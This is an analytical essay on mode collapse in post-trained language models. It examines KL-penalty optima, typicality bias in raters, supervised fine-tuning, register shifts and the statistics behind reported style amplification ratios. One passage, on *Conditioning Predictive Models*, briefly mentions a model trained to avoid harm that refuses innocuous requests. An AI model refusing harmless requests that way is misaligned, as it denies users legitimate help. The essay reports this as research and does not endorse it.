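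Reward models may well give different scores to equally good replies. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of six leading reward models. The scores correlated less strongly with the human ratings among answers that people rated about equally. Some of that drop is expected, because a correlation shrinks when one of the two quantities hardly varies. But if a reward model gives two equally good replies scores that differ by 0.3, the formula treats the difference as a real preference.

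GX-Chen and colleagues also consider equal rewards, which all correct answers receive when a program marks answers right or wrong. The exponential factors cancel, so the odds between two correct replies stay the same as in the reference model. Suppose a model solves a sum by one method 18% of the time, by another 2% of the time, and gets it wrong the other 80%. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum almost eliminates the errors and uses the two methods 90% and 10% of the time. The odds between them were nine to one before training, and a smaller $\beta$ would not change them.

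"Collapse" is a rather strong word for this second case. The target has a single high peak, but the correct answers are no less varied than in the reference model. Training has only failed to spread them out. GX-Chen and colleagues show that raising the rewards of good but unlikely replies can increase diversity without reducing quality, both in language models and in models that design molecules. This supports their claim that the objective determines the spread, but it is little evidence of how much variety ordinary chat training removes.

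Some researchers dispute this diagnosis. The penalty above uses the "reverse" KL divergence, which many researchers regard as mode-seeking because a model can ignore parts of the reference distribution without a large penalty. The "forward" version, which swaps the two distributions, is generally thought to cover all the modes. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) count the reverse version among the faults of standard training on checkable answers, after which models often do better on a single attempt but worse when allowed several. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that these expectations about the two divergences don't hold when the divergence is a penalty added to a reward. Swapping the divergence changes the target distribution, but the new target can also be concentrated in one place.

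*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same optimum: that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because $\pi^*$ gives every reply a probability above zero if the reference model does. The premise is correct, but a reply with a probability of one in 11 trillion will almost certainly not appear even in 50 million samples.

### When the favourite earns the larger update

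So far the argument has been about where training would end up if it reached its optimum. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the route. They consider the average reward alone, without the penalty, and follow an idealised learner that keeps a separate adjustable score for every possible outcome. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, and its advantage $a_i$ is its reward minus the current average, then

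$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

The update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, because the learner tries likely outcomes more often. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more frequent one becomes even more likely relative to the other, which gives it a still larger share of the next update.

In a made-up example, a model gives two equally good replies probabilities of 6% and 4%, and a bad reply the other 90%. Each good reply has a reward of 1, and the bad one has a reward of 0. When training that follows the equation has lowered the bad reply to 1%, the first good reply is at about 91.5% and the second at about 7.5%. The odds of the first against the second have risen from 1.5 to about 12, even though their rewards are equal. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the odds at 1.5.

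The two accounts disagree about ties, and which one applies depends on the strength of the penalty. Collapse is inevitable, as Sinha and colleagues call it, only when the average reward is the whole objective. They accept that a penalty opposes the pressure toward collapse and say that developers must tune it carefully.

Their experiments also differ from chat. In one, the learner moved through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. When trained with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each attempt against others in its group, the learner ended up mostly in one region. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by the estimated frequency of its outcome, the learner visited all four, and the distance from the intended distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, with sixteen such regions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.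 A language model also doesn't keep a separate score for each reply. Its replies depend on the same weights, so training on one also changes the others.

### Typicality bias

Neither argument predicts which reply will win. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who rate answers prefer familiar text. They cite work in psychology suggesting that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to trust text that is easy to read. A base model gives high probability to text of a familiar kind, so they use its log-probability as a measure of typicality and write the reward as

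$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \epsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of the reply, $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}\,e^{\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\beta}$$

The last factor equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$, and $\epsilon$ disappears in the normalisation. Therefore

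$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Among replies with the same true usefulness, the optimum raises the reference probabilities to a power $\gamma$ above 1, which is equivalent to sampling whole replies at a temperature of $1/\gamma$. Jokes, stories and names should lose the most diversity, because many answers are about equally good. The theory could also explain why different companies' models converge. Base models trained on similar web text will give high probability to similar replies, and sharpening would shift all of them further towards those replies.

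Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias with HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was rated more helpful more often than chance. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. An answer one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of the higher helpfulness rating. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.46 and 0.49.

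In a second test, five smaller base models assigned probabilities to both answers in 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The more probable answer matched the recorded preference 51.6% to 61.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, since GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one dataset and good writing may be more probable under a base model because it is good. Matching answers by correctness in HelpSteer only partly controls for quality, as two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or relevance.

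A more serious difficulty concerns the size of the effect. The derivation uses the log-probability of the whole reply, but Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per token. If the raters' bias works on the average, then for replies of $T$ tokens the power is

$$\gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta T}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, this is 6.7 for a reply of one token, about 1.29 for twenty tokens and 1.02 for 300. The bias would drastically narrow the choice of a name but would sharpen the distribution over essays far less. It could still affect the choice between longer texts of different kinds. If the tokens of one 300-token reply were on average 0.5 nats more predictable than those of another, the bias would multiply the odds in its favor by about 17.

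Typicality bias by itself can only strengthen an existing favourite, because raising probabilities to a power can't change their order. But in Janus's random-number tests, the ranking of numbers in text-davinci-002 appeared unrelated to the ranking in davinci. The top number was 97 in text-davinci-002 and 42 in davinci. Janus suspected that text-davinci-002 came from a different base model, code-davinci-002, but that model's ranking didn't match either. Something in post-training must have created new favourites as well as strengthening old ones.

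### Three phrasings

Even where the theory of typicality bias holds exactly, it doesn't predict huge amplification ratios. Suppose a base model has three equally useful ways to phrase an opening sentence, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and human writers use them at the same rates. With an $\alpha$ of 0.4 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the original formula raises each probability to the fifth power, giving 0.03125, 0.00243 and 0.00032. Dividing each by their sum, 0.034, gives new probabilities of about 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01.

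| | Before | After | Amplification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasing A | 0.5 | 0.92 | 1.8 |
| Phrasing B | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Phrasing C | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 1.49 bits | 0.45 bits | |
| Effective number of phrasings | 2.8 | 1.4 | |

The model has lost most of its variety here, and a reader who saw ten of its replies would probably find the same opening in nine of them. Yet that opening's amplification ratio is only 1.8, and it could not have exceeded 2 because the opening already had half the probability. Severe mode collapse can therefore leave every amplification ratio close to 1.

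Sharpening leaves clearer traces in the features that have almost disappeared. Phrasing C is down to a twentieth of its former rate, and that ratio would keep falling towards zero at higher powers. By this reasoning, the near-absence of semicolons in Mahapatra's counts is a more natural symptom of sharpening than the abundance of headers. Headers would become more common only if the base model already preferred them for that prompt. If they were one of two equally useful layouts, a power of 5 would raise their probability from 0.6 to 0.88, but would lower it from 0.4 to 0.12.

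A direct reward for a feature, by contrast, can produce a large amplification ratio without making layouts less varied. If 1% of a reference model's replies have headers, and raters like headers enough to add 0.3 to the reward, then at a $\beta$ of 0.1 the share rises to about 17%, an amplification ratio of about 17. The choice between headers and no headers also becomes less predictable, with its entropy rising from 0.08 to 0.65 bits.

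### Narrowing without a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also narrow a model, even though it uses no reward and no raters' choices between answers. It raises the probability of the example answers. If $p$ is the distribution the examples come from and $q$ is the model's, the average loss is the entropy of $p$ plus $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is smallest when $q$ equals $p$. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the variety of its examples, and would be narrow if they were.

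The number of sources therefore matters. If ten human writers each contribute a tenth of the examples and each have their own way of opening an answer, a model that learns this data perfectly will use ten openings, each a tenth of the time. If a developer replaces the writers with two language models that each supply half the examples and have one stock opening, the trained model will use only two openings, each half the time. Real training sets can come close to this, as with the reasoning variant of Olmo 3 and its two source models.

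Skobelev and colleagues tested whether SFT has a tendency to narrow apart from what is in the examples. They measured the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same:

$$C(p) = \sum_y p(y)^2, \qquad R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

A ratio $R$ above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than its target does. Before four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on people's answers to three large social surveys, three of them had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With enough training examples, all four came close to 1. On programming problems, where the measure was how similar the programs were rather than whether they matched exactly, the ratios initially ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and training moved them towards the human level of 1 from both directions.

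They also prove that the gap between $C(q)$ and $C(p)$ can't exceed the square root of $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. This bound is useful for short survey answers but of little use for long replies, because small errors at each token add up. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over 300 tokens, which gives a bound of about 1.7. Since collision probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed 1 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out.

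A shortage of examples can also reduce variety. If people choose between two answers equally often, small samples might lead one model to learn a 70% to 30% split and another to learn the reverse. The models are right on average, but two answers from the same model match 58% of the time, compared with 50% for people. Skobelev and colleagues show that this random error always increases repetition. Systematic error can increase or decrease it, so a poorly trained model may be more varied than its examples.

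Training data does not always predict which answer a model will favour. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), by Hamilton and Mimno, examines a lighthouse keeper called Elias who recurs in stories by recent models. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, of which about 3,053, or 3.8%, contained at least one of eleven unusual words typical of the pattern. Those few stories disproportionately influence the ones the model writes. Neither copying nor typicality bias easily explains this, since Elias is an uncommon name in literature, on the web and in the post-training data. They suggest, as a question for later work, that alignment might favour the most harmless stories a model has seen. A reward for harmlessness could make such a story more likely through the exponential factor, even if its initial probability was low.

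Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After DPO, 40% to 79% of the questions in a truthfulness test got answers that all meant the same thing. Karouzos and colleagues found that the largest loss came during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others.

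## The case that the model has changed register and kept its range

Both explanations so far assume that the model has lost variety. The deflationary view is that it has lost little or none. An assistant asked for a detailed analysis should write exposition, and exposition has more headers and fewer semicolons than a mixed collection of text. On this view, a large amplification ratio mainly reflects the prompts the model received.

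### The right style for the prompt

Mahapatra's idea of context shift starts from the same premise, that models learn the correct probabilities for each context. None of the prompts in that study asks for a story, a letter or a conversation. Even collections of human text differ greatly from each other. In Mahapatra's samples, headers are about 800 times as frequent in the Pile as in Dolma, and semicolons about six times as frequent. If the Pile were a model's output and Dolma the baseline, the model would appear to overuse headers to an extreme degree. Some of the difference probably comes from source code, where semicolons often end statements and the # that marks a header can start a comment, and no one would expect an essay on remote work to match those rates.

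The deflationary view also makes a prediction about spread. If $X$ is the number of headers in a text and $K$ is its register, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}[\text{Var}(X \mid K)] + \text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[X \mid K])$$

The total variance is the average variance within registers plus the variance between the registers' averages. A model that only receives requests for reports can't show any variation between registers, but its reports should vary as much as human reports do.

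Suppose reports make up 10% of a corpus and have 10 headers on average, with a standard deviation of 4, while the other texts have none. The whole corpus then has a mean of 1 header and a standard deviation of about 3.3. A model that writes only reports, exactly as people write them, has an amplification ratio of 10 against the whole corpus and a standard deviation of 4. Compared with human reports alone, its ratio is 1 and its spread is unchanged. If the register explanation is complete, comparisons within one register should always show a ratio of 1 and an unchanged spread.

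### One answer in place of several

A change of register could also explain why a chat model's answers resemble each other. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that a chat model often gives in one long answer what a base model spreads over several short ones. They took five answers from the base version of Llama 2 7B and five from its chat version to each of 434 questions on disputed subjects, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended questions, such as who was the greatest woman in history.

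By the usual kind of measure, the chat model had lost diversity. Lake and colleagues measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of different words they shared by the total number of different words in the pair, ignoring common words and word endings. Average similarity rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model on the disputed questions, and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended ones. The answers also became about eleven times as long on the disputed questions and nearly four times as long on the others. Longer answers to the same question tend to share more words, but length can't fully explain the rise, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the disputed questions were a quarter as long as the Llama chat model's and their similarity was higher, at 0.45.

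Lake and colleagues then compared each chat answer with five base-model answers to the same question to see what the chat answer had left out. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer's information the chat answer covered and how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with a lot of new information tended to be unhelpful, and one was just a block of structured data. The helpful base answers mostly contained information that was also in the chat answer.

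GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the disputed questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model gave both sides much more often and its answers varied less. Lake and colleagues call this a move from distributional pluralism, where different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers the range of reasonable views.

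If a base model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, the entropy of its stance is 0.67 nats. A chat model that sets out both cases every time has an entropy of zero. A measure of variation between answers would record only this loss, even though each reader now sees both arguments. However, the five chat answers no longer show that "yes" was the more common view.

This is better evidence for the deflationary view than anything about headers, because it concerns content. But GPT-4, the judge, is itself a post-trained assistant and may find text in an assistant's style more helpful. Where a program can check the answers, researchers can separate lost errors from lost variety without such a judge. Five samples also miss most rare views. If 2% of base answers express a view, there is a 90% chance that none of the five does. Lake and colleagues tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters,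 and only on English questions, and they warn against relying on the result in high-stakes settings.

They also tried to make the base models imitate the chat models without any training. In the most successful version, the prompt contained example questions with the chat model's answers, plus a summary of the target answer. The best of five attempts by the Llama base model had a similarity to the chat answer of 0.33 on the open-ended questions and 0.31 on the disputed ones. Two answers from the chat model had an average similarity to each other of 0.34 and 0.36, respectively. This comparison favors the base model, because its best of five attempts is compared with an average and the summary reveals much of the content.

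Even so, the base model could already write like an assistant. Lake and colleagues take this as support for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the conjecture that post-training mostly amplifies a kind of answer the base model could already give. But a chat model has kept its range only if it can still write in the other ways the base model could, and the imitation experiment didn't test that.

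### When narrowing is intended

Similar answers are not always a fault. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight categories by which differences between answers would matter to a user. A question with one correct answer should get that answer every time. A maths problem also has one correct answer, but it is useful to see different methods. Riddles should differ in their creative elements, not just their wording, and advice should differ in its point of view.

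In a small user study, 22 people judged whether pairs of answers from GPT-4o were meaningfully different. Half received the definition for the relevant category and half received only a general one. Jain and colleagues then gave the category definitions to three language models and asked them to judge the same pairs. The models' judgements correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority view of the people who had only the general definition. Embedding distance correlated with that view at 0.78, and difference in vocabulary at 0.63. On questions with one correct answer, these two measures did much worse, at 0.43 and 0.25, because the same answer in different words can look like diversity.

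Asking for variety without specifying what should vary can make a model change answers that should stay the same. On questions with one correct answer, higher temperatures and general requests for diversity led the models to give an average of about two different answers in five attempts. Instructions written for that category of question kept the three commercial models to one answer. In preliminary experiments, Jain and colleagues also found that meaningful diversity does not necessarily collapse during post-training, even though earlier work had found that token entropy falls.

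By this standard, a repeated layout is no great loss in answers to Mahapatra's prompts. Someone who asks about the effects of globalisation may want several perspectives but has little need for the number of headers to vary. Repeating the same argument every time would be a fault, but the stylistic ratios can't detect it. Chat models still fall short of the standard on creative requests, where Jain and colleagues found their default answers too uniform.

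Narrowing can be useful even when the model is uncertain. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". Answering "probably" every time is better than answering "yes" 90% of the time and "no" the other 10%. If the assistant varied its answers that way, two people who asked the same question would get contradictory replies 18% of the time.

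The example only works if the 90% is accurate. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) accepts that users may want only the single best output in translation or summarisation. But it treats a collapsed distribution as a failure in general, partly because larger models' probabilities are often well calibrated, meaning they match how often the model is right. *Open Problems* also cites OpenAI's finding that RLHF worsened GPT-4's calibration on question answering. A model that consistently answers "probably" may therefore have lost the information it needs to choose that word.

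*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further and suggests that mode collapse might be desirable for safety. The proposal is to use language models to predict what people would write, for example to produce safety research. For that purpose, text that no person would write is a serious problem. The argument relies on the two directions of KL divergence. Suppose people give reply A half the time, reply B the other half, and reply C never.

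| | A | B | C | KL(people ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Broad model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.11 | infinite |
| Narrow model | 100% | 0% | 0% | infinite | 0.69 |

Pre-training penalises KL(people ‖ model), so the broad model does well even though one in ten of its replies is something no person would write. If human approval stands in for the probability that a person would write something, RLHF penalises KL(model ‖ people). Under that penalty the narrow model does better, even though it leaves out half of what people write.

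The same passage treats mode collapse as a warning sign. If models trained by reinforcement learning differ systematically from pre-trained ones in this way, they may also differ in more harmful ways, as when a model trained to avoid harm refuses innocuous requests. The argument that the narrowing is useful also presupposes that the model's range has narrowed, so it can't support the claim that the model has kept its range.

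Narrowing may also help a model plan. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when continuing their own text, and that their probabilities were less concentrated on text from other sources. The proposed explanation is that a model needs to be confident about what it will write next in order to plan a long answer. This fits the deflationary view fairly well, because the extreme concentration seems to be limited to the model's own output. The explanation is still a hypothesis, and a model could be more certain than its planning requires.

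Intended narrowing is hardest to defend where people disagree. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that when people's values are diverse, uniform outputs are inevitably biased towards one part of the distribution. A model can avoid this bias by setting out both sides of a controversy, but not when someone asks for a single recommendation. If it always suggests flowers for Mother's Day, each suggestion may be fine, but flowers will suit some families better than others.

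### Comparing like with like

Researchers can test the register explanation directly by asking a model for one kind of text and comparing the result with human text of that kind. *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025) did this for Wikipedia, news and "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), an online forum for simple explanations. The researchers gave instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models the first 256 words of each Wikipedia article or the first 180 words of each news article, and asked them to expand it in the style of the source. For ELI5 they gave only the thread title. They used a temperature of 1.0, so sampling did not sharpen the distribution.

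They compared the texts on five measures. One was the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which uses the length of words and sentences to estimate the school grade a reader needs. The others measured grammatical complexity, including the number of different grammatical relations in a sentence and how deeply its phrases nest. In the main comparison, the Llama texts varied less than the human texts in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and domain. The exception was nesting depth on ELI5, where the two varied about equally.

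| Texts | Mean Flesch–Kincaid grade | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| News, human | 12.6 | 8.2 |
| News, Llama 2 | 12.7 | 2.1 |
| News, Llama 3 | 13.8 | 3.2 |
| Wikipedia, human | 10.8 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, Llama 2 | 12.4 | 2.1 |

Llama 2's news articles had almost exactly the same average grade as the human ones, but only about a quarter of the standard deviation. A ratio of averages would be very close to 1 and would not show this narrowing.

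The drop from 8.2 to 2.1 probably overstates the effect, because Ju and colleagues calculated these grades without cleaning the text, and a human article containing a long list without full stops could get an absurdly high grade. In the Wikipedia data, Llama 2's articles had about twice as many sentences as the originals. Averaging over twice as many sentences can reduce the standard deviation of an article's score by up to 29%, which would take it from 2.7 to 1.9, so the extra length alone could explain the fall to 2.1 that Ju and colleagues found. But they also counted the different grammatical relations and phrase types in individual sentences, which involves no averaging over an article, and those counts had a smaller spread in all three domains.

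One model could reproduce the spread of articles written by thousands of people, even with one continuation per article, if it had the correct probabilities for each opening. The openings would preserve many of the differences between articles, and random sampling would supply the rest. The fact that one model wrote all the copies is therefore weak support for the register explanation. The prompts are better support. They asked for "well-structured" articles and gave every article in a domain the same minimum length, which could make anyone's writing more uniform. Ju and colleagues had no group of people follow the same instructions, so the size of this effect is unknown.

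The averages are more favourable to the register explanation. The models mostly made news and Wikipedia articles more complex than the originals, while their ELI5 answers were about as complex as the human ones or simpler. If the models had one fixed style, all three kinds of text would have moved towards the same level of complexity. Ju and colleagues conclude that the models distinguish between domains to some extent but produce an exaggerated version of each kind of text.

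When Ju and colleagues read some of the texts, they found habits that don't belong to the domain. Llama 2's Wikipedia article on the letter A ended with a paragraph that started "In conclusion" and praised the letter as important and versatile. Its news articles often ended like advertisements. These are only examples, but "in conclusion" is one of the most over-used phrases in Mahapatra's counts, and a request for an encyclopaedia article doesn't explain why the model used it.

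### Whether the style adapts

The best objection to the register explanation is that it predicts the model will adapt its style to the request. If the model uses headers and formal phrasing because it was asked for exposition, it should drop them when asked for conversation or fiction, and its text should then resemble human conversation or fiction.

Linguists have tested this with Douglas Biber's 1988 method, which places texts on several dimensions by the grammatical features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from involved text, such as a chat between friends, to informational text, such as a technical report. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), every model tested produced spoken conversation that was less involved than people's, as we would expect if an expository style persisted. But most models made academic text more narrative than people do, so a general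 drift towards exposition can't fully explain the results.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, applied Biber's method to 16 models, comparing a collection of contemporary British English texts with machine-written counterparts. They found shifts specific to each model and genre, which *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) summarizes, and concluded that there is no single "AI language". Models could imitate some dimensions, such as how narrative a text is, more easily than others. Some studies of fiction, however, find that models converge on the same features across genres, which is harder to reconcile with a change of register.

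The reply to the objection is that a model can adapt its writing without adapting it completely. A person can write letters, reports and stories that all fit their purpose and still have recognisable habits, which linguists call an idiolect. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) tests whether ChatGPT-3.5 has a stable idiolect and whether that idiolect permits variation between registers. On this reply, the unwanted "in conclusion" is part of an idiolect, and the model changes register when a simple instruction to write prose removes nearly all headings and lists, as *The Last Fingerprint* reports.

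This reply gives up part of the original claim, because an idiolect is a departure from how people write in the same register. Treating "an assistant writing an encyclopaedia article" as its own register would make almost any departure from human writing count as a change of register. Milička and colleagues found that base models generally followed the style of a genre better than instruction-tuned ones. If both kinds of model continue the same human texts, the choice of texts can't explain this difference, which is a problem for the idea that the prompts are responsible.

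## What an amplification ratio can and cannot show

A change of register explains only part of the exaggerated style. How much it leaves unexplained depends on the size of the exaggeration, which the published ratios don't measure reliably. Mahapatra's largest ratio, 209,675% for headers, is for a model that seems to have written fewer than one header per 1,000 tokens.

### The largest ratio recomputed

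Mahapatra published the baseline rate of each feature, so multiplying a ratio by its baseline gives the rate in the model's output. The rates worked out this way below are arithmetic, not figures that Mahapatra reports. Headers make up 0.000042% of Dolma, the baseline for the two OLMo models, and 0.034% of the Pile, the baseline for the other eleven. For OLMo-Instruct, the model with the record ratio,

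$$P_M = 2096.75 \times 0.000042\% \approx 0.088\%$$

or about 0.88 headers per 1,000 tokens. If we divide the same rate by the Pile's 0.034%, the ratio is about 259%. The model's output is identical in both calculations, and the 800-fold difference comes entirely from the choice of corpus.

At Mahapatra's average output length of 300 tokens, this rate is about one header per four outputs. Mahapatra writes that the model puts headers in "nearly every output", but that could only be true if most outputs ran close to the 1,024-token limit and had one header each.

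All of this assumes that the percentages are shares of tokens. The preprint describes them this way in one place, but elsewhere gives rates per 1,000 words or per 1,000 tokens. If the baseline table were in counts per 1,000 tokens, the model's header rate would be ten times lower still, but the ratios would not change.

Another result suggests an error in the units or the counting. Claude 3.5 Haiku's ratio for bullet points is 13,855%, and the rate of bullet points in the Pile is 0.112%. This would mean the model wrote 155 bullet points per 1,000 tokens, or one for every six or seven tokens, which is hard to believe. In *The Last Fingerprint*, the same model's essays had 5.36 headings, bullet points, bold phrases and numbered lists combined per 1,000 words. Mahapatra's rule matches "•", "-" and "*", so it may also have counted hyphens, or the asterisks that mark bold text.

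### Thirteen headers

Mahapatra sampled 100,000 documents from the Pile, about 30 million tokens, and a comparable number from Dolma. Multiplying the rates by 30 million gives roughly the number of occurrences each baseline is based on.

| Feature | Rate in the Pile | Rate in Dolma | Occurrences, Pile | Occurrences, Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semicolons | 0.876% | 0.140% | 263,000 | 42,000 |
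| Bullet points | 0.112% | 0.0089% | 34,000 | 2,700 |
| Em dashes | 0.038% | 0.074% | 11,000 | 22,000 |
| Headers | 0.034% | 0.000042% | 10,000 | 13 |
| "In conclusion" | 0.0014% | 0.00046% | 420 | 140 |
| "Delve into" | 0.00006% | 0.00042% | 18 | 126 |
| "It's worth noting" | 0 | 0.000021% | 0 | 6 |

The record ratio therefore has a denominator of about 13 headers. If headers occurred independently, a count of 13 would be compatible with a true average of about 7 to 22, and the ratio could be about 1,200 to 3,800. The real uncertainty is larger because headers come in groups. One technical manual could contain all 13, in which case a sample without it would have no headers and the ratio would be undefined.

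Mahapatra vouches for the baseline only where a feature's frequency is at least 0.01%. By that standard, 14 of the 24 features are too rare in the Pile and 16 are too rare in Dolma. All ten words and phrases, from "delve into" to "robust", fall below the threshold in both. Even above it, the baseline can be noisy. The standard deviation of the header rate between Pile documents is 2.13%, so for 100,000 documents the standard error of the average is

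$$\frac{2.13\%}{\sqrt{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0067\%$$

which is a fifth of the 0.034% average. OLMo-Instruct's ratio against the Pile is then somewhere between about 1.9 and 4.2. For "navigate", the standard error is about three quarters of the rate itself.

Other researchers have also had to work with small baselines. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that abstracts with two words from one group of markers became six times more common in 2023, but warned that the baseline was only 122 papers. That is still nine times the number of headers in the Dolma sample.

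A phrase that never occurs in the baseline has no ratio, because calculating one would require dividing by zero. Mahapatra therefore defines the ratio only for features with a baseline above zero. "It's worth noting" does not occur in the Pile sample, yet the results list its average and peak as 0.0%. For the eleven models compared with the Pile, that zero can't be a measured ratio, but a reader could easily take it to mean that models avoid the phrase.

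When the baseline count is zero, adding a small number to every count makes the division possible, but the ratio then depends largely on the number added. Suppose a model uses a phrase 10 times in 300,000 tokens, and the phrase never appears in 30 million baseline tokens. Adding one to both counts gives a ratio of about 1,100, and adding a half gives about 2,100. A lower limit is more defensible. Since the phrase never appears in the baseline sample, its true baseline rate is unlikely to be above 3 in 30 million, so the ratio is probably at least 330.

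### Headings without their marks

Web pages often have headings, so 13 headers in 30 million tokens is a surprisingly low count. The likely reason is that programs that extract text from web pages typically keep the words and discard the HTML tags that mark headings, which leaves each heading as a short, unmarked line. Mahapatra's rule identifies headings by the # used in Markdown, a simple formatting notation, so it would miss these lines.

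A chat model writes #, and the chat interface turns it into a heading. Counting # in model output and in a human corpus therefore compares headings that still have their marks with headings that may have lost them. The Pile keeps more of these marks, probably because it includes material from GitHub and Stack Exchange, where people write in Markdown. Mahapatra doesn't examine why the two corpora differ so much. To compare model and human headings fairly, a researcher could convert the model's Markdown to a web page and run it through the extraction program that produced the corpus, or use only human documents that still have their original formatting.

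Em dashes are a well-documented case of the same thing. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, first looked for them in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and found none. An audit showed that PubMed preserves typographic punctuation in only about 0.6% of abstracts and standardises the rest. With PubMed as the baseline, any model that used em dashes would seem to overuse them enormously, even if it used them only as often as the scientists did.

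### One model in thirteen

OLMo-Instruct accounts for about 96% of the sum of the 13 models' header ratios. The other twelve models average about 785%. If the Pile were the baseline for all twelve, they would have written about 2.7 headers per 1,000 tokens on average, three times as many as OLMo-Instruct. The true figure could be lower, because one of the twelve, the base version of OLMo, has Dolma as its baseline and its header ratio isn't published. The model that Mahapatra singles out for its headers may therefore have used fewer of them than a typical model in the study.

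An arithmetic mean is a poor summary of ratios because it depends on which rate we divide by. Suppose one model uses a feature 100 times as often as people do and another uses it a hundredth as often. The mean ratio of model rate to human rate is about 50, which looks like heavy over-use. If we instead divide the human rate by the model rate, the mean is also about 50, which now looks like heavy under-use. The geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is 1 either way.

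The published totals are enough to put limits on the better summaries for headers. The geometric mean of the other twelve ratios can't exceed their arithmetic mean of 7.85, so the geometric mean of all thirteen is at most

$$\left(2096.75 \times 7.85^{12}\right)^{1/13} \approx 12$$

The median is at most about 16, because six of the twelve other models would have to be at or above it and their ratios add up to only 94. The published average is 169. (The geometric mean has a weakness of its own, since it drops to zero if a single model never uses the feature. The median does not.)

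Mahapatra also gives each model an overall score, the mean of its 24 ratios. The arithmetic mean of those scores is 1,547%, but their geometric mean is 835% and their median is 821%, so a typical model scores about half the arithmetic mean.

In an analysis in Mahapatra's appendix, the three structural features (headers, bullet points and numbered lists) account for 98.4% of the variance in the models' overall scores, while tonal features, such as hedging, account for 0.1%. But the two groups track the models' ranking about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.56 and 0.52. The results differ because a single huge value, like the extreme model's, can dominate the variance but can move a ranking by only a few places.

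A mean ratio can hide exaggeration as well as inflate it. A model that used one feature at 20 times the human rate and never used the other 19 would have a mean ratio of 1. Mahapatra compares models by how far their mean ratio is from 1, so this model would get a perfect score.

### Ratios and gaps

Studies of scientific writing avoid several of these problems by comparing a kind of text with earlier text of the same kind. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, analysed 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024. For each word they found $p$, the share of 2024 abstracts that contained it at least once. They estimated $q$, the share to expect without language models, by extending the trend from 2021 and 2022. They then reported two measures of excess use:

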